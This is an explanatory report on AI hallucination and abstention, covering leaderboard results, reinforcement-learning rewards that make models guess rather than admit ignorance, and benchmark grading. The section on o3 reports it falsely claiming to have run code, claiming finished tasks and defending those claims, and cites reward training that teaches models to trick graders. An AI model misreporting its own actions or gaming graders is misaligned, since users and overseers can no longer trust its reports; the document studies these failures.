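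These results fit the argument by Kalai and colleagues that a model with little knowledge can more easily recognise its limits. But small models do not reliably do so. Gemma 3's 4-billion-parameter version got 8% right and 91% wrong, which leaves about 1% for abstentions and partly correct answers, although the prompt told it that admitting ignorance was better than being wrong. Some commercial models also reverse the trend. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had a hallucination rate of 82%, against 50% for the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro. Llama 3.1 405B had a rate of 51% when the benchmark launched, between the rates of the two smaller Llama models.

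The smallest models can have low hallucination rates even when they answer almost no questions correctly. Qwen3.5's 0.8-billion-parameter version had a hallucination rate of 37%, far below the rest of its family, but it got only 1% of the questions right. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 1%, which a model can reach by declining almost everything.

### Changes to the test since its launch

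Comparing scores from different dates requires some care, because Artificial Analysis changed both the grader and the questions. Accuracy for the same models rose by one to three points between the launch and March 2026. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for instance, rose from 53% to 56%, and its net score from 13 to 16. A new grader is a likely reason, as Gemini 3 Flash had replaced the original one by the following summer. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Flash with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and scores rose slightly. Most models moved by less than a point on the Intelligence Index, but that figure also reflects updates to other tests.

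The larger break came in October 2026 with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that no longer separated models well and 600 that it had published, corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new version, but Claude Fable 5.1, with the same settings, had a net score of 43 in September and 46 on the new questions.

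A smaller question set also makes small gaps less meaningful. If the 3,000 questions are a random sample of those Artificial Analysis could have asked, the net score of a model that gets 68% right and 22% wrong has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Differences of a point or two between leading models may therefore depend on which questions were included.

### Successive models from five developers

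The next table lists five developers' models in rough order of release. Most rows use the March 2026 figures, which are directly comparable. Some later summaries from Artificial Analysis named only the three leading models on each measure, so a few entries are limits instead of exact figures. For example, if a model ranked in the top three on hallucination rate but not on net score, its net score can't have been higher than the third-place model's. "About" marks figures calculated from two rounded ones. Brackets after a model's name give its version or reasoning setting.

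| Model | Figures from | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Declined or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | March 2026 | 20% | 38% | −11 | 50% |
| o1 | March 2026 | 35% | 69% | −11 | 20% |
| o3 | March 2026 | 38% | 87% | −15 | 8% |
| GPT-5 (high) | March 2026 | 41% | 82% | −8 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | March 2026 | 38% | 51% | 6 | 30% |
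| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | March 2026 | 44% | 80% | −1 | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | about 86% | 20 | about 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | at most 65% | at most 64% | 44 | at least 12% |
| **Google** | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2026 | 39% | 87% | −14 | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | March 2026 | 56% | 91% | 16 | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55% | 50% | 33 | 22% |
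| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October 2026, v1.1 | about 59% | 11% | 54 | about 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | October 2026, v1.1 | at most 49% | 4% | at most 46 | at least 48% |
| **Anthropic** | | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | March 2026 | 28% | 39% | 0 | 44% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (reasoning) | March 2026 | 22% | 29% | 0 | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 48% | 5 | 33% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (reasoning) | March 2026 | 32% | 47% | 0 | 36% |
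| Claude Opus 4.5 (reasoning) | March 2026 | 46% | 60% | 13 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | March 2026 | 46% | 61% | 14 | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | September 2026 | 67% | about 73% | 43 | about 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | October 2026, v1.1 | 68% | about 69% | 46 | about 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | October 2026, v1.1 | at most 66% | at most 57% | 48 | at least 14% |
| **xAI** | | | | | |
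| Grok 3 | March 2026 | 28% | 85% | −32 | 11% |
| Grok 4 | March 2026 | 41% | 64% | 4 | 21% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | April 2026 | at most 32% | 17% | at most 20 | at least 55% |
| **DeepSeek** | | | | | |
| V3 (December 2024) | March 2026 | 25% | 89% | −41 | 8% |
| R1 (January 2025) | March 2026 | 31% | 90% | −31 | 7% |
| R1 (May 2025) | March 2026 | 31% | 84% | −27 | 11% |
| V3.2 (reasoning) | March 2026 | 33% | 82% | −21 | 12% |

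The last column consists mostly of abstentions, since partly correct answers seem to be rare. They make up at most 4% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses, for example.

The five developers' models changed in different ways. OpenAI's became much less likely to decline between GPT-4o and o3, and the pattern has been uneven since. GPT-5.1 declined or partly answered 30% of the questions, while GPT-5.2 did so for 11%. GPT-5.2's share of right answers was 6 points higher than GPT-5.1's, and its share of wrong answers was about 13 points higher. GPT-6 Astra then gained 24 net points over GPT-5.5. Its accuracy can't have risen by more than about 9 points, so most of the gain came from giving fewer wrong answers.

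The hallucination rate of Anthropic's models rose from 29% for Claude 4 Sonnet to about 73% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Wrong answers rose only slightly, from 22% of questions to about 24%, while accuracy tripled from 22% to 67%. The newer model correctly answers many of the questions that the older one declined. But it seldom admits ignorance on the questions it still fails, where users most need a warning.

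By contrast, Google's newer models gave fewer wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 53% of the questions wrong, Gemini 3 Pro 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 22%. On the new question set, the figure was about 5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 2% for Gemini 4 Argon. But Argon declined so often that it got fewer than half of the questions right, while Claude Fable 5.1 got 68%. Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If each error loses one point, Carbon leads Fable 5.1 by 54 to 46. If each error loses three points, Carbon still scores about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

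Grok 4.20 shows a similar trade-off. In April 2026 it had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 17%, compared with 64% for Grok 4. But its accuracy was at most 32%, below Grok 4's 41%. DeepSeek's models changed more slowly, and V3.2 still gave a wrong answer on 82% of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

### Sudden drops with little change in knowledge

In some cases the hallucination rate fell steeply from one release to the next while accuracy stayed almost the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 1% fewer right answers than Gemini 3 Pro and 44% fewer wrong ones. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, got 29% right with a hallucination rate of 90%. Its successor, GLM-5, got 27% right with a hallucination rate of 34%.

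MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, comes closest to a comparison of one model with itself. The February 2026 update had a hallucination rate of 48%, against 91% for the earlier version with reasoning on. Accuracy fell from 25% to 20%. The update gave 19% fewer right answers and 43% fewer wrong ones, so it did not simply decline more questions at random.

Changes in post-training seem a more likely explanation for these drops than a large increase in size, which should have raised accuracy. The figures don't show what the developers changed or whether they did so with this leaderboard in mind. The earlier models probably already had some ability to tell which of their answers were doubtful, as the evidence on internal signals in smaller models also suggests.

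### Effort settings and fallback models

Many reasoning models let the user choose how much they reason before answering, and this choice can change the hallucination rate as much as a new release does. The next table lists six examples from the March 2026 figures, ordered from least to most reasoning.

| Model | Settings | Accuracy | Error rate | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
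| GPT-5 | minimal, low, medium, high | 28%, 37%, 39%, 41% | 62%, 47%, 49%, 49% | 86%, 76%, 80%, 82% | −34, −10, −10, −8 |
| GPT-5 mini | minimal, medium, high | 18%, 22%, 24% | 72%, 33%, 41% | 88%, 42%, 54% | −54, −11, −17 |
| GPT-5.2 | off, medium, xhigh | 29%, 38%, 44% | 43%, 38%, 45% | 61%, 61%, 80% | −14, 0, −1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | low, high | 47%, 56% | 45%, 40% | 85%, 91% | 2, 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off, max | 45%, 46% | 42%, 33% | 76%, 61% | 3, 14 |
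| GLM-4.6 | off, on | 21%, 27% | 52%, 69% | 66%, 95% | −32, −42 |

Switching reasoning on had no consistent effect on hallucination rates. It cut Claude Opus 4.6's rate by 15 points but raised GLM-4.6's by 29. GPT-5.1's rate fell the most, from 90% without reasoning to 51% at the high setting.

Once models were reasoning, though, higher effort went with a lower chance of declining questions they couldn't answer. Eleven models appeared at two or more levels of reasoning, leaving out "minimal" and "off", and all eleven had a higher hallucination rate at the highest level listed than at the lowest. All but Gemini 3 Pro also gave more wrong answers in total. Accuracy rose in nine of the eleven, so the extra reasoning helped models find answers, but it also led them to answer questions they would otherwise have declined and to get many of those wrong. Between medium and xhigh, for example, GPT-5.2's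 accuracy rose by 6 points and its error rate rose by 7.

The choice of setting complicates comparisons between releases. At its medium setting, GPT-5.2 has a hallucination rate of 61%, 10 points above GPT-5.1 at high. At xhigh the gap is 28 points. Leaderboards tend to feature the highest settings, where accuracy is usually best, so they may understate how often a model declines at the settings people normally use.

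Artificial Analysis also labels the leading Claude models with a fallback, listing Claude Fable 5 with "Opus 4.8 Fallback" and Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 with "Default Fallback". These labels apparently mean that another model responds when the main one doesn't handle a request. If so, the scores are for the combined system, and some answers, right or wrong, may have come from the fallback model.

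### What size, release date and developer predict

Size is a good predictor of how much a model knows, but not of how often it declines to answer when it doesn't know. Within a family, the larger model is more often the one that answers anyway. This partly matches what Zhou and colleagues found in older models, but it is now only a tendency, with clear exceptions such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Release date predicts net score better than it predicts abstention. The best net score on the original questions rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 33 in March 2026 and 44 in September, far more than a change of grader could explain. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 38 points more than Claude 4.1 Opus had at launch, gaining 31 points from more right answers and about 7 from fewer wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17 points more than Gemini 3 Pro, entirely because it gave fewer wrong answers. A newer model is therefore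 likely to answer more questions correctly than the one before it, but users can't assume that it will be more likely to admit ignorance.

A developer's past hallucination rates are a useful guide to its newer models for a few months at most. In November 2025, Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates, and Google's latest models were among the most likely to guess rather than abstain. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked two of Google's Gemini 4 models lowest, ahead of Cohere's Command A+ at 14%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first in accuracy but had a hallucination rate of about 69%. OpenAI's rate fell by about 30 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, then rose by almost as much with GPT-5.2. These reversals suggest that willingness to abstain does not depend mainly on a model's knowledge, which changed much less between those releases than behaviour did.

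## Why did some reasoning models invent more facts than the models before them?

On AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's o3 declined far fewer questions than o1, the reasoning model before it. OpenAI had already seen a similar change on PersonQA, its internal test of questions about people and publicly available facts about them. In the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, both released in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3 gave wrong answers on PersonQA twice as often as o1, and that o4-mini did so three times as often as o1.

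### OpenAI's figures for o3 and o4-mini

The accuracy and error rates in the next table come from the system card. The other columns are calculated from them.

| Test and model | Accuracy | Error rate | Declined | Correct when attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% | 30% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% | 80% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% | 75% |
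| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 52% | 83% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 49% | 100% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 20% | 99% |

OpenAI calls the second figure the "hallucination rate" but doesn't state what it is a share of. The two figures can't both be shares of attempted answers, because they would then add up to 100%, and for o1 on PersonQA they add up to 63%. Reading them as shares of all questions fits every row, as well as the results that Kalai and colleagues got for o4-mini on SimpleQA.

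OpenAI attributed the difference between o1 and o3 to o3 making more claims overall, which leads to both more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. The PersonQA figures fit this explanation. Per 100 questions, o3 attempted 92 and o1 attempted 63, and o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. Counting right answers minus wrong ones, o3 trails o1 by 26 to 31. It scores higher than o1 only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 of the credit for a right one.

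This doesn't explain why o3 attempted so much more, and OpenAI wrote that finding the cause would take more research. It expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. Less knowledge explains why o4-mini got fewer questions right than o1, but not why it attempted 84% of the questions when o1 attempted only 63%, since a model that knows less has more reason to decline. An earlier small reasoning model, o3-mini, had an error rate of only 14.8% on PersonQA.

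No outsider can check these results, because OpenAI has not released PersonQA. In his blog entry *21st April 2025*, Willison (2025) wrote that as far as he could tell OpenAI had shared no further details of the test, and he doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. On SimpleQA, which is public, o3's error rate was only 7 percentage points higher than o1's, and its share of right answers was 2 points higher. Even that gap in error rates is uncertain, because OpenAI's later figures for o3 were 54% right and 46% wrong, which would put its error rate only 2 points above o1's.

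### Claims about actions that never happened

o3 also made things up about its own work. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, tested a pre-release version and reported in April 2025 that it often claimed to have run code that it had no means of running, then defended the claim when questioned. OpenAI later acknowledged the problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3 would sometimes make false claims about actions it had taken, say it had finished tasks it hadn't, or fabricate prior experiences.

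These inventions differ from getting a birthday wrong, because whether the model ran any code depends on what happened in the conversation, not on its training text. More knowledge of the world would not have prevented them.

OpenAI suggested that reinforcement learning could cause both kinds of invention. During this training, models may learn to be overconfident, to cheat or to trick graders that make mistakes, even when their own reasoning shows uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward.

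### How a reward for right answers makes abstention rarer

To teach models to reason, developers mainly use problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and programming tasks. In the simplest scheme, a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The model makes many attempts, and training makes those that earn more than the average more likely and those that earn less than the average less likely.

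An abstention always earns 0 under this scheme. If any attempt succeeds, the average reward is above 0, so abstentions score below average and become rarer. A wrong answer also earns 0, so the model is rewarded no more for admitting ignorance than for guessing wrongly.

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question half the time, and one in five of its answers is right. In 100 attempts it gives 10 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and abstains 50 times. The average reward is 0.1.

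- Each right answer is 0.9 above the average, which adds up to a push of +9.
- Each wrong answer is 0.1 below it, which adds up to −4.
- Each abstention is also 0.1 below it, which adds up to −5.

Training therefore gives answering, right and wrong combined, a push of +5 and abstaining a push of −5. If the model can learn the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions both disappear, which is what the developer wants. But if each question concerns a different obscure fact that the model has never stored, practice can't teach it the answers and can change only how often it tries to answer.

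The next table shows how this model changes over training, assuming its answers always have a 20% chance of being right. Each round of training multiplies the odds that it answers by *e*^0.2, or about 1.22, where 0.2 is the amount by which the average reward for answering exceeds the reward for abstaining. Actual algorithms change the odds by different amounts, but in the same direction.

| Rounds of training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
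|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 10 | 18% | 70% | 12% |
| 20 | 20% | 79% | 2% |

Accuracy doubles even though the model has learned no facts, and the error rate nearly doubles too. A developer who tracked only accuracy would see steady progress. Deducting a point for each wrong answer would encourage the model to abstain, because answering would then earn −0.6 on average and abstaining would still earn 0.

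The push is weaker on questions the model rarely gets right. With a 2% chance of success, the same shift would take ten times as many rounds. A model's tendency to answer obscure questions may therefore come mostly from habits it picks up on problems it can often solve. Researchers can test whether such habits carry over from one subject to another.

### Adding unsolvable problems to the training

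Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran an experiment close to this example in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used reinforcement learning to train four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A right answer earned a reward of 1. A wrong answer earned 0, and so did "I don't know", because every problem had a solution.

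After this training, all four models declined less often on each of three sets of unanswerable questions. Two sets contained maths problems, and the third, SelfAware, included questions such as where all aliens are located. On UMWP, a set of school maths problems with missing or faulty information, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B declined 30% of the questions before the training and 8% after it. The drop on SelfAware shows that training on maths can also make models decline fewer factual questions. The rates had little room to fall, though, because the models declined no more than about 20% of unanswerable questions on average before the training.

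Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with a fraction of the problems replaced by unsolvable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned 1. They had o3-mini write these by altering the original problems, for example by deleting a condition. In one original problem, consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 are on a blackboard. Someone erases one, the average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The altered version left out the starting number. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. That is possible, but there could also be 35 numbers starting from 18, in which case the erased number would be 21. After training with unsolvable problems, the same model concluded that it didn't have enough information and replied "I don't know".

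Each cell in the next table gives two figures, the first after training only on solvable problems and the second after replacing 10% of those problems with unsolvable ones. The first three columns of results show the share of unanswerable questions the model declined, and the last two show its accuracy on solvable problems.

| Model | Declined, UMWP | Declined, SelfAware | Declined, altered competition problems | Accuracy, school maths (GSM8K) | Accuracy, 2023 competition (AMC) |
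|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 81% | 1%, 94% | 1%, 73% | 90%, 88% | 55%, 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 9%, 99% | 2%, 90% | 90%, 85% | 57%, 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 4% | 16%, 35% | 0%, 1% | 80%, 80% | 57%, 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 79% | 1%, 70% | 0%, 75% | 83%, 79% | 15%, 12% |

Both runs trained the model to reason, using the same algorithm and the same number of problems. They differed only in whether the training ever rewarded admitting ignorance. Replacing 1% of the problems had little effect on any model. Replacing 10% barely changed the smallest model, but at 30% it declined about 90% of unanswerable questions.

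The extra caution lowered the three Qwen models' accuracy on the 2023 competition problems by 7 to 10 points, though that test has only 40 questions. On a larger set of Olympiad problems, which were much harder for the models, accuracy fell by only 1 or 2 points. Part of the loss may come from faulty training data. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and judged that only 87% of those written by o3-mini were unanswerable. Training on the other 13% would have rewarded the models for giving up on problems they might have solved.

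The SelfAware results don't establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. All of the SelfAware questions they used were unanswerable, and all of their answerable tests were in maths and related subjects, so a model that said "I don't know" to every question outside those subjects would have scored just as well. Declining a solvable problem that was too hard for the model also earned no reward, so the training taught the models to spot defective problems rather than to admit when a sound problem was beyond them.

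### Reasoning models and the models they came from

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result with a much broader set of questions. The researchers, at Meta, reviewed 82 existing datasets and assembled a benchmark of 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some of the questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal taste. Others concern facts that may have changed since the model's training, leave out necessary information, or don't make clear what the user wants. In one example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

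The benchmark also has maths and science questions to test reasoning models on their strongest subjects. For most of these, Kirichenko and colleagues took problems from well-known tests and deleted everything before the final question. They counted a response as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was wrong with the question. A small Llama model classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

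To isolate the effect of reasoning, one study compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. The two were a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model, and s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Abstention fell by 24% on average. It also fell on maths and science questions, while accuracy on the solvable ones rose. When a question lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often invented it and then solved the resulting problem.

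The comparison tests the reward only indirectly, because both models learned to reason by training on worked examples from stronger reasoning models, without a further round of reinforcement learning. They may have picked up the habit of always reaching an answer from those examples.

The Tülu 3 models allow a better test of the reward, because their developers published a copy after each stage of post-training. The models were trained first on example answers, then on human preferences, and finally with reinforcement learning on maths and on instructions that a program can check. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention generally improved in the first two stages and got worse in the third, in both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models. On questions with missing information, though, abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage. They suspect that the example answers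 included too few such questions. Earlier stages of training can therefore also teach a model to answer when it shouldn't.

Model size had almost no effect on abstention. Llama 3.1 abstained about equally often with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the two best models on average were GPT-4o and the fairly small Qwen 2.5 32B. OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on some questions with false premises but not overall.

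### Doubts that do not reach the answer

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to notice that something is missing, but it did not consistently increase abstention in tests by Kirichenko and colleagues. They cut off s1.1's chain of thought after 512 to 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) and made it answer. With more reasoning, its accuracy rose on solvable problems, while its abstention stayed about the same on school maths problems with deleted context and fell on UMWP. DeepSeek's Llama model behaved the same way. Results for o1, whose reasoning effort users can set, were mixed.

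The grader found more expressions of uncertainty when it read the chain of thought as well as the final answer. Some of these meant little, because training had encouraged s1.1 to interrupt itself with "Wait" and check its work, and counting them as abstentions made the measure less precise. *AbstentionBench* also cites research suggesting that a chain of thought can mislead readers about how a model reached its answer. Still, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

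In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) use these doubts to decide when to stop a model's reasoning. They compared chains of thought for 400 maths problems and for versions of the same problems with information removed. They then compiled 102 phrases typical of reasoning about the defective versions, such as "impossible to determine" and "without the details". Their method counts these phrases while the model reasons and stops it when they become unusually frequent. The developer can then have the system reply "I don't know" or ask the user for the missing information.

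The threshold for unusually frequent doubt phrases is based on how the model reasons about sound problems. Suppose a developer records 99 chains of thought on such problems and will accept mistakenly halting at most 5% of sound problems. One version of the method finds the highest density of doubt phrases at any checkpoint in each chain, then sets the threshold at the 95th lowest of these 99 values. A new sound problem of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of crossing it. The developer doesn't need to collect defective problems in the new subject, which would be difficult because users can leave out information in so many ways.

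Xie and colleagues tested 12 reasoning models from families including DeepSeek, Qwen and Xiaomi's MiMo. They report gains in efficiency and reliability, with the largest in maths. If just counting phrases can tell defective problems from sound ones, the reasoning already contains the relevant doubts, and the failure comes afterwards, when the model chooses an answer.

That holds for problems where careful reading reveals a gap. It is less clear for PersonQA, because a question about someone's career may be sound, and reasoning about it will not necessarily show that what the model recalls is wrong.

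### GPT-5 and later models

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which consists of a fast model for most questions and a reasoning model for harder ones. The next table compares these two models with the ones they replaced, GPT-4o and o3. The first three rows come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and the last two come from the system card.

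| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5, fast model | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of factual claims that were wrong | 12.9% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| Responses with at least one major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| Correct claims per response | 6.8 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| Accuracy on SimpleQA, without web search | 44% | 46% | 54% | 55% |
| Error rate on SimpleQA, without web search | 52% | 47% | 46% | 40% |

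In these conversations, o3 made wrong claims about as often as GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers. On SimpleQA, o3 made fewer errors than GPT-4o. So OpenAI's figures don't show that reasoning models in general invent more facts than chat models do. The PersonQA result compared o3 with an earlier reasoning model that had been unusually willing to decline to answer.

The reasoning version of GPT-5 made far fewer errors than o3. If the percentages apply to all claims taken together, o3 made about 8.8 claims per response, of which 1.1 were wrong, and GPT-5 made about 7.5, of which 0.3 were wrong. GPT-5 therefore made about 0.5 fewer correct claims and 0.8 fewer wrong claims per response. This was a much better tradeoff than the change from o1 to o3, which increased both correct and wrong claims.

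The gap was also wide on long answers to prompts from two public tests, one of which asks for biographies of notable people. Without web search, 24.2% of o3's claims in the biographies were wrong, compared with 3.7% of GPT-5's, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With search, the rates were 5.7% and 1.0%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. OpenAI used language models as graders in all of these tests. For the long answers, the grader was o3 itself, which checked claims online. The grader for the ChatGPT prompts agreed with human reviewers about 75% of the time.

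OpenAI changed its training for the GPT-5 reasoning model by giving it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were programming tasks with an obstacle that the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled a search tool or removed an image that the user's question depended on. The next table gives the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive in similar tests.

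| Test | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web search with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

GPT-5's gains were largest on tests that resembled its training. On AbstentionBench, a broader benchmark, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined rose only from 44% to 53%. The full model's change on SimpleQA was similarly modest, although the smaller version declined far more often than o4-mini. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to browse more effectively and to make fewer errors from memory, so the gains can't all be attributed to the new rewards.

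Progress after GPT-5 was uneven. The news site Aigazine, summarising OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, reports that on prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations, 1.1% of claims by GPT-5's reasoning model were wrong, against 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 had the highest error rate in these second-hand figures, yet it declined to answer most often of the three on AA-Omniscience. One possible reason is that a model with web search can avoid many errors by looking things up, so its readiness to decline matters less. Other developers' reasoning models also differed on AA-Omniscience, where Google's Gemini 4 models seldom bluffed and DeepSeek's V3.2 still usually did.

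### Reasoning, reward or size

Model size explains the least. It had almost no effect on abstention in AbstentionBench, and o4-mini's error rate on PersonQA was more than three times that of o3-mini, which is also a small reasoning model. A smaller model knows less, which lowers its accuracy, but it can decline the questions it can't answer.

Reasoning plays some part. Longer chains of thought made s1.1 less likely to abstain, and most models on AA-Omniscience gave more wrong answers at higher effort settings. A long search is likely to turn up a plausible answer, which the model may then accept. But in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the models trained with unsolvable problems behaved completely differently from those trained without them, though both reasoned. GPT-5 also reasons at length, but it invents much less than o3.

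The strongest evidence points to the reward used in training. When researchers changed only the reward, abstention collapsed or recovered. Tülu 3's loss of abstention during reinforcement learning supports the same explanation. The effect also depends on how often the model abstained beforehand. DeepSeek's V3 chat model already declined almost no questions on AA-Omniscience, and the R1 reasoning model built from it had nearly the same hallucination rate.

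The data used in other stages of training matters as well. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on example answers, after estimating which examples most affected the models' readiness to admit ignorance. In one of these, a user asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the sample answer described what they had in common. Rewriting the answers in 2.5% of the examples as admissions of ignorance made the models abstain more, and rewriting them to encourage answering made the models abstain less. Removing the same examples, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects. The changes in abstention from rewriting did not involve reinforcement learning or long reasoning.

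The explanation is still an inference for o3. OpenAI also trained o1 by reinforcement learning on chains of thought, yet o1 declined 37% of the PersonQA questions. Something else must have changed between the two models, such as the amount of that training, the mix of problems or the treatment of "I don't know", and OpenAI's system card for o3 doesn't identify it. The controlled experiments also used small models and questions with no valid answer, whereas PersonQA questions are about facts on record. A direct test would train two copies of one large model on the same problems, giving only one copy credit for admitting ignorance, and then ask both about obscure people.

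## Does grading push models to guess?

Developers test models during training and before release, usually on public benchmarks that let outsiders compare competing models. Kalai and colleagues argue that these public scores help explain why assistants still state guesses as fact after post-training. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so developers who want to rank well have a reason to prefer models that guess.

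### Why guessing never lowers an accuracy score

Suppose a grader scores every response 1 or 0, always scores an abstention 0, and would score at least one possible answer 1. The chances a test-taker assigns to the possible answers being right must add up to at least 100%, so at least one answer has some chance of scoring 1, and abstaining has none. Under right-or-wrong grading, some answer therefore always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the test-taker is.

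In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues imagine a Model A that always admits when it is unsure and an otherwise identical Model B that guesses instead. If both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and one in ten of B's guesses is right, B scores 64% and A scores 60%. B also makes 36 false statements, which don't affect its score.

This argument identifies the best strategy for getting a high score, but it doesn't establish that models learn to follow it. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They claim instead that evaluations influence developers, who choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by their effect on benchmark scores. Developers may therefore drop a technique that reduces errors if it also loses a few right answers and so lowers the score.

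Greater capability weakens the incentive to guess, because a model that knows more has fewer questions it can't answer. But some incentive remains, because some questions, such as those about unlisted birthdays, will stay unanswerable however large the model is.

### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

To find out how common right-or-wrong grading is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed four influential leaderboards in mid-2025, which together use ten benchmarks. Two, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on a single test.

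| Benchmark | What it tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects, multiple choice | None |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following detailed writing instructions | None intended |
| Omni-MATH | Competition maths | None |
| WildBench | Replies to real users' requests | Some, but perhaps less than for a flawed answer |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 difficult tasks of many kinds | None |
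| MATH, level 5 | Hard competition maths | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | None |
| SWE-bench | Fixing 2,294 real software problems | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert questions | None in the main score |

WildBench uses language models as graders, which score each reply from 1 to 10. Their instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. A grader following these instructions could score an invented answer higher than an honest admission of ignorance. Language models that grade maths can also mark long, wrong solutions as correct, which rewards bluffing even where the answer is not in dispute.

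Kalai and colleagues chose these benchmarks for their influence, so their review doesn't show how all benchmarks work. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, and some reward models for not guessing. One test of social bias describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb, and the correct option is that nobody can tell.

The review also predates many of the tests that developers now use, but the current Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which combines nine newer tests, follows much the same pattern. Two of its tests mark work done in a computer terminal as pass or fail. Another passes a reply about a long document only if it meets every criterion. A revised version of Humanity's Last Exam has the model state its confidence, but the index counts only whether the answer is right. The published method describes credit for declining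 to answer in just one test, AA-Omniscience, where the hallucination rate accounts for 5 of the index's 100 points.

### o4-mini against GPT-5-mini

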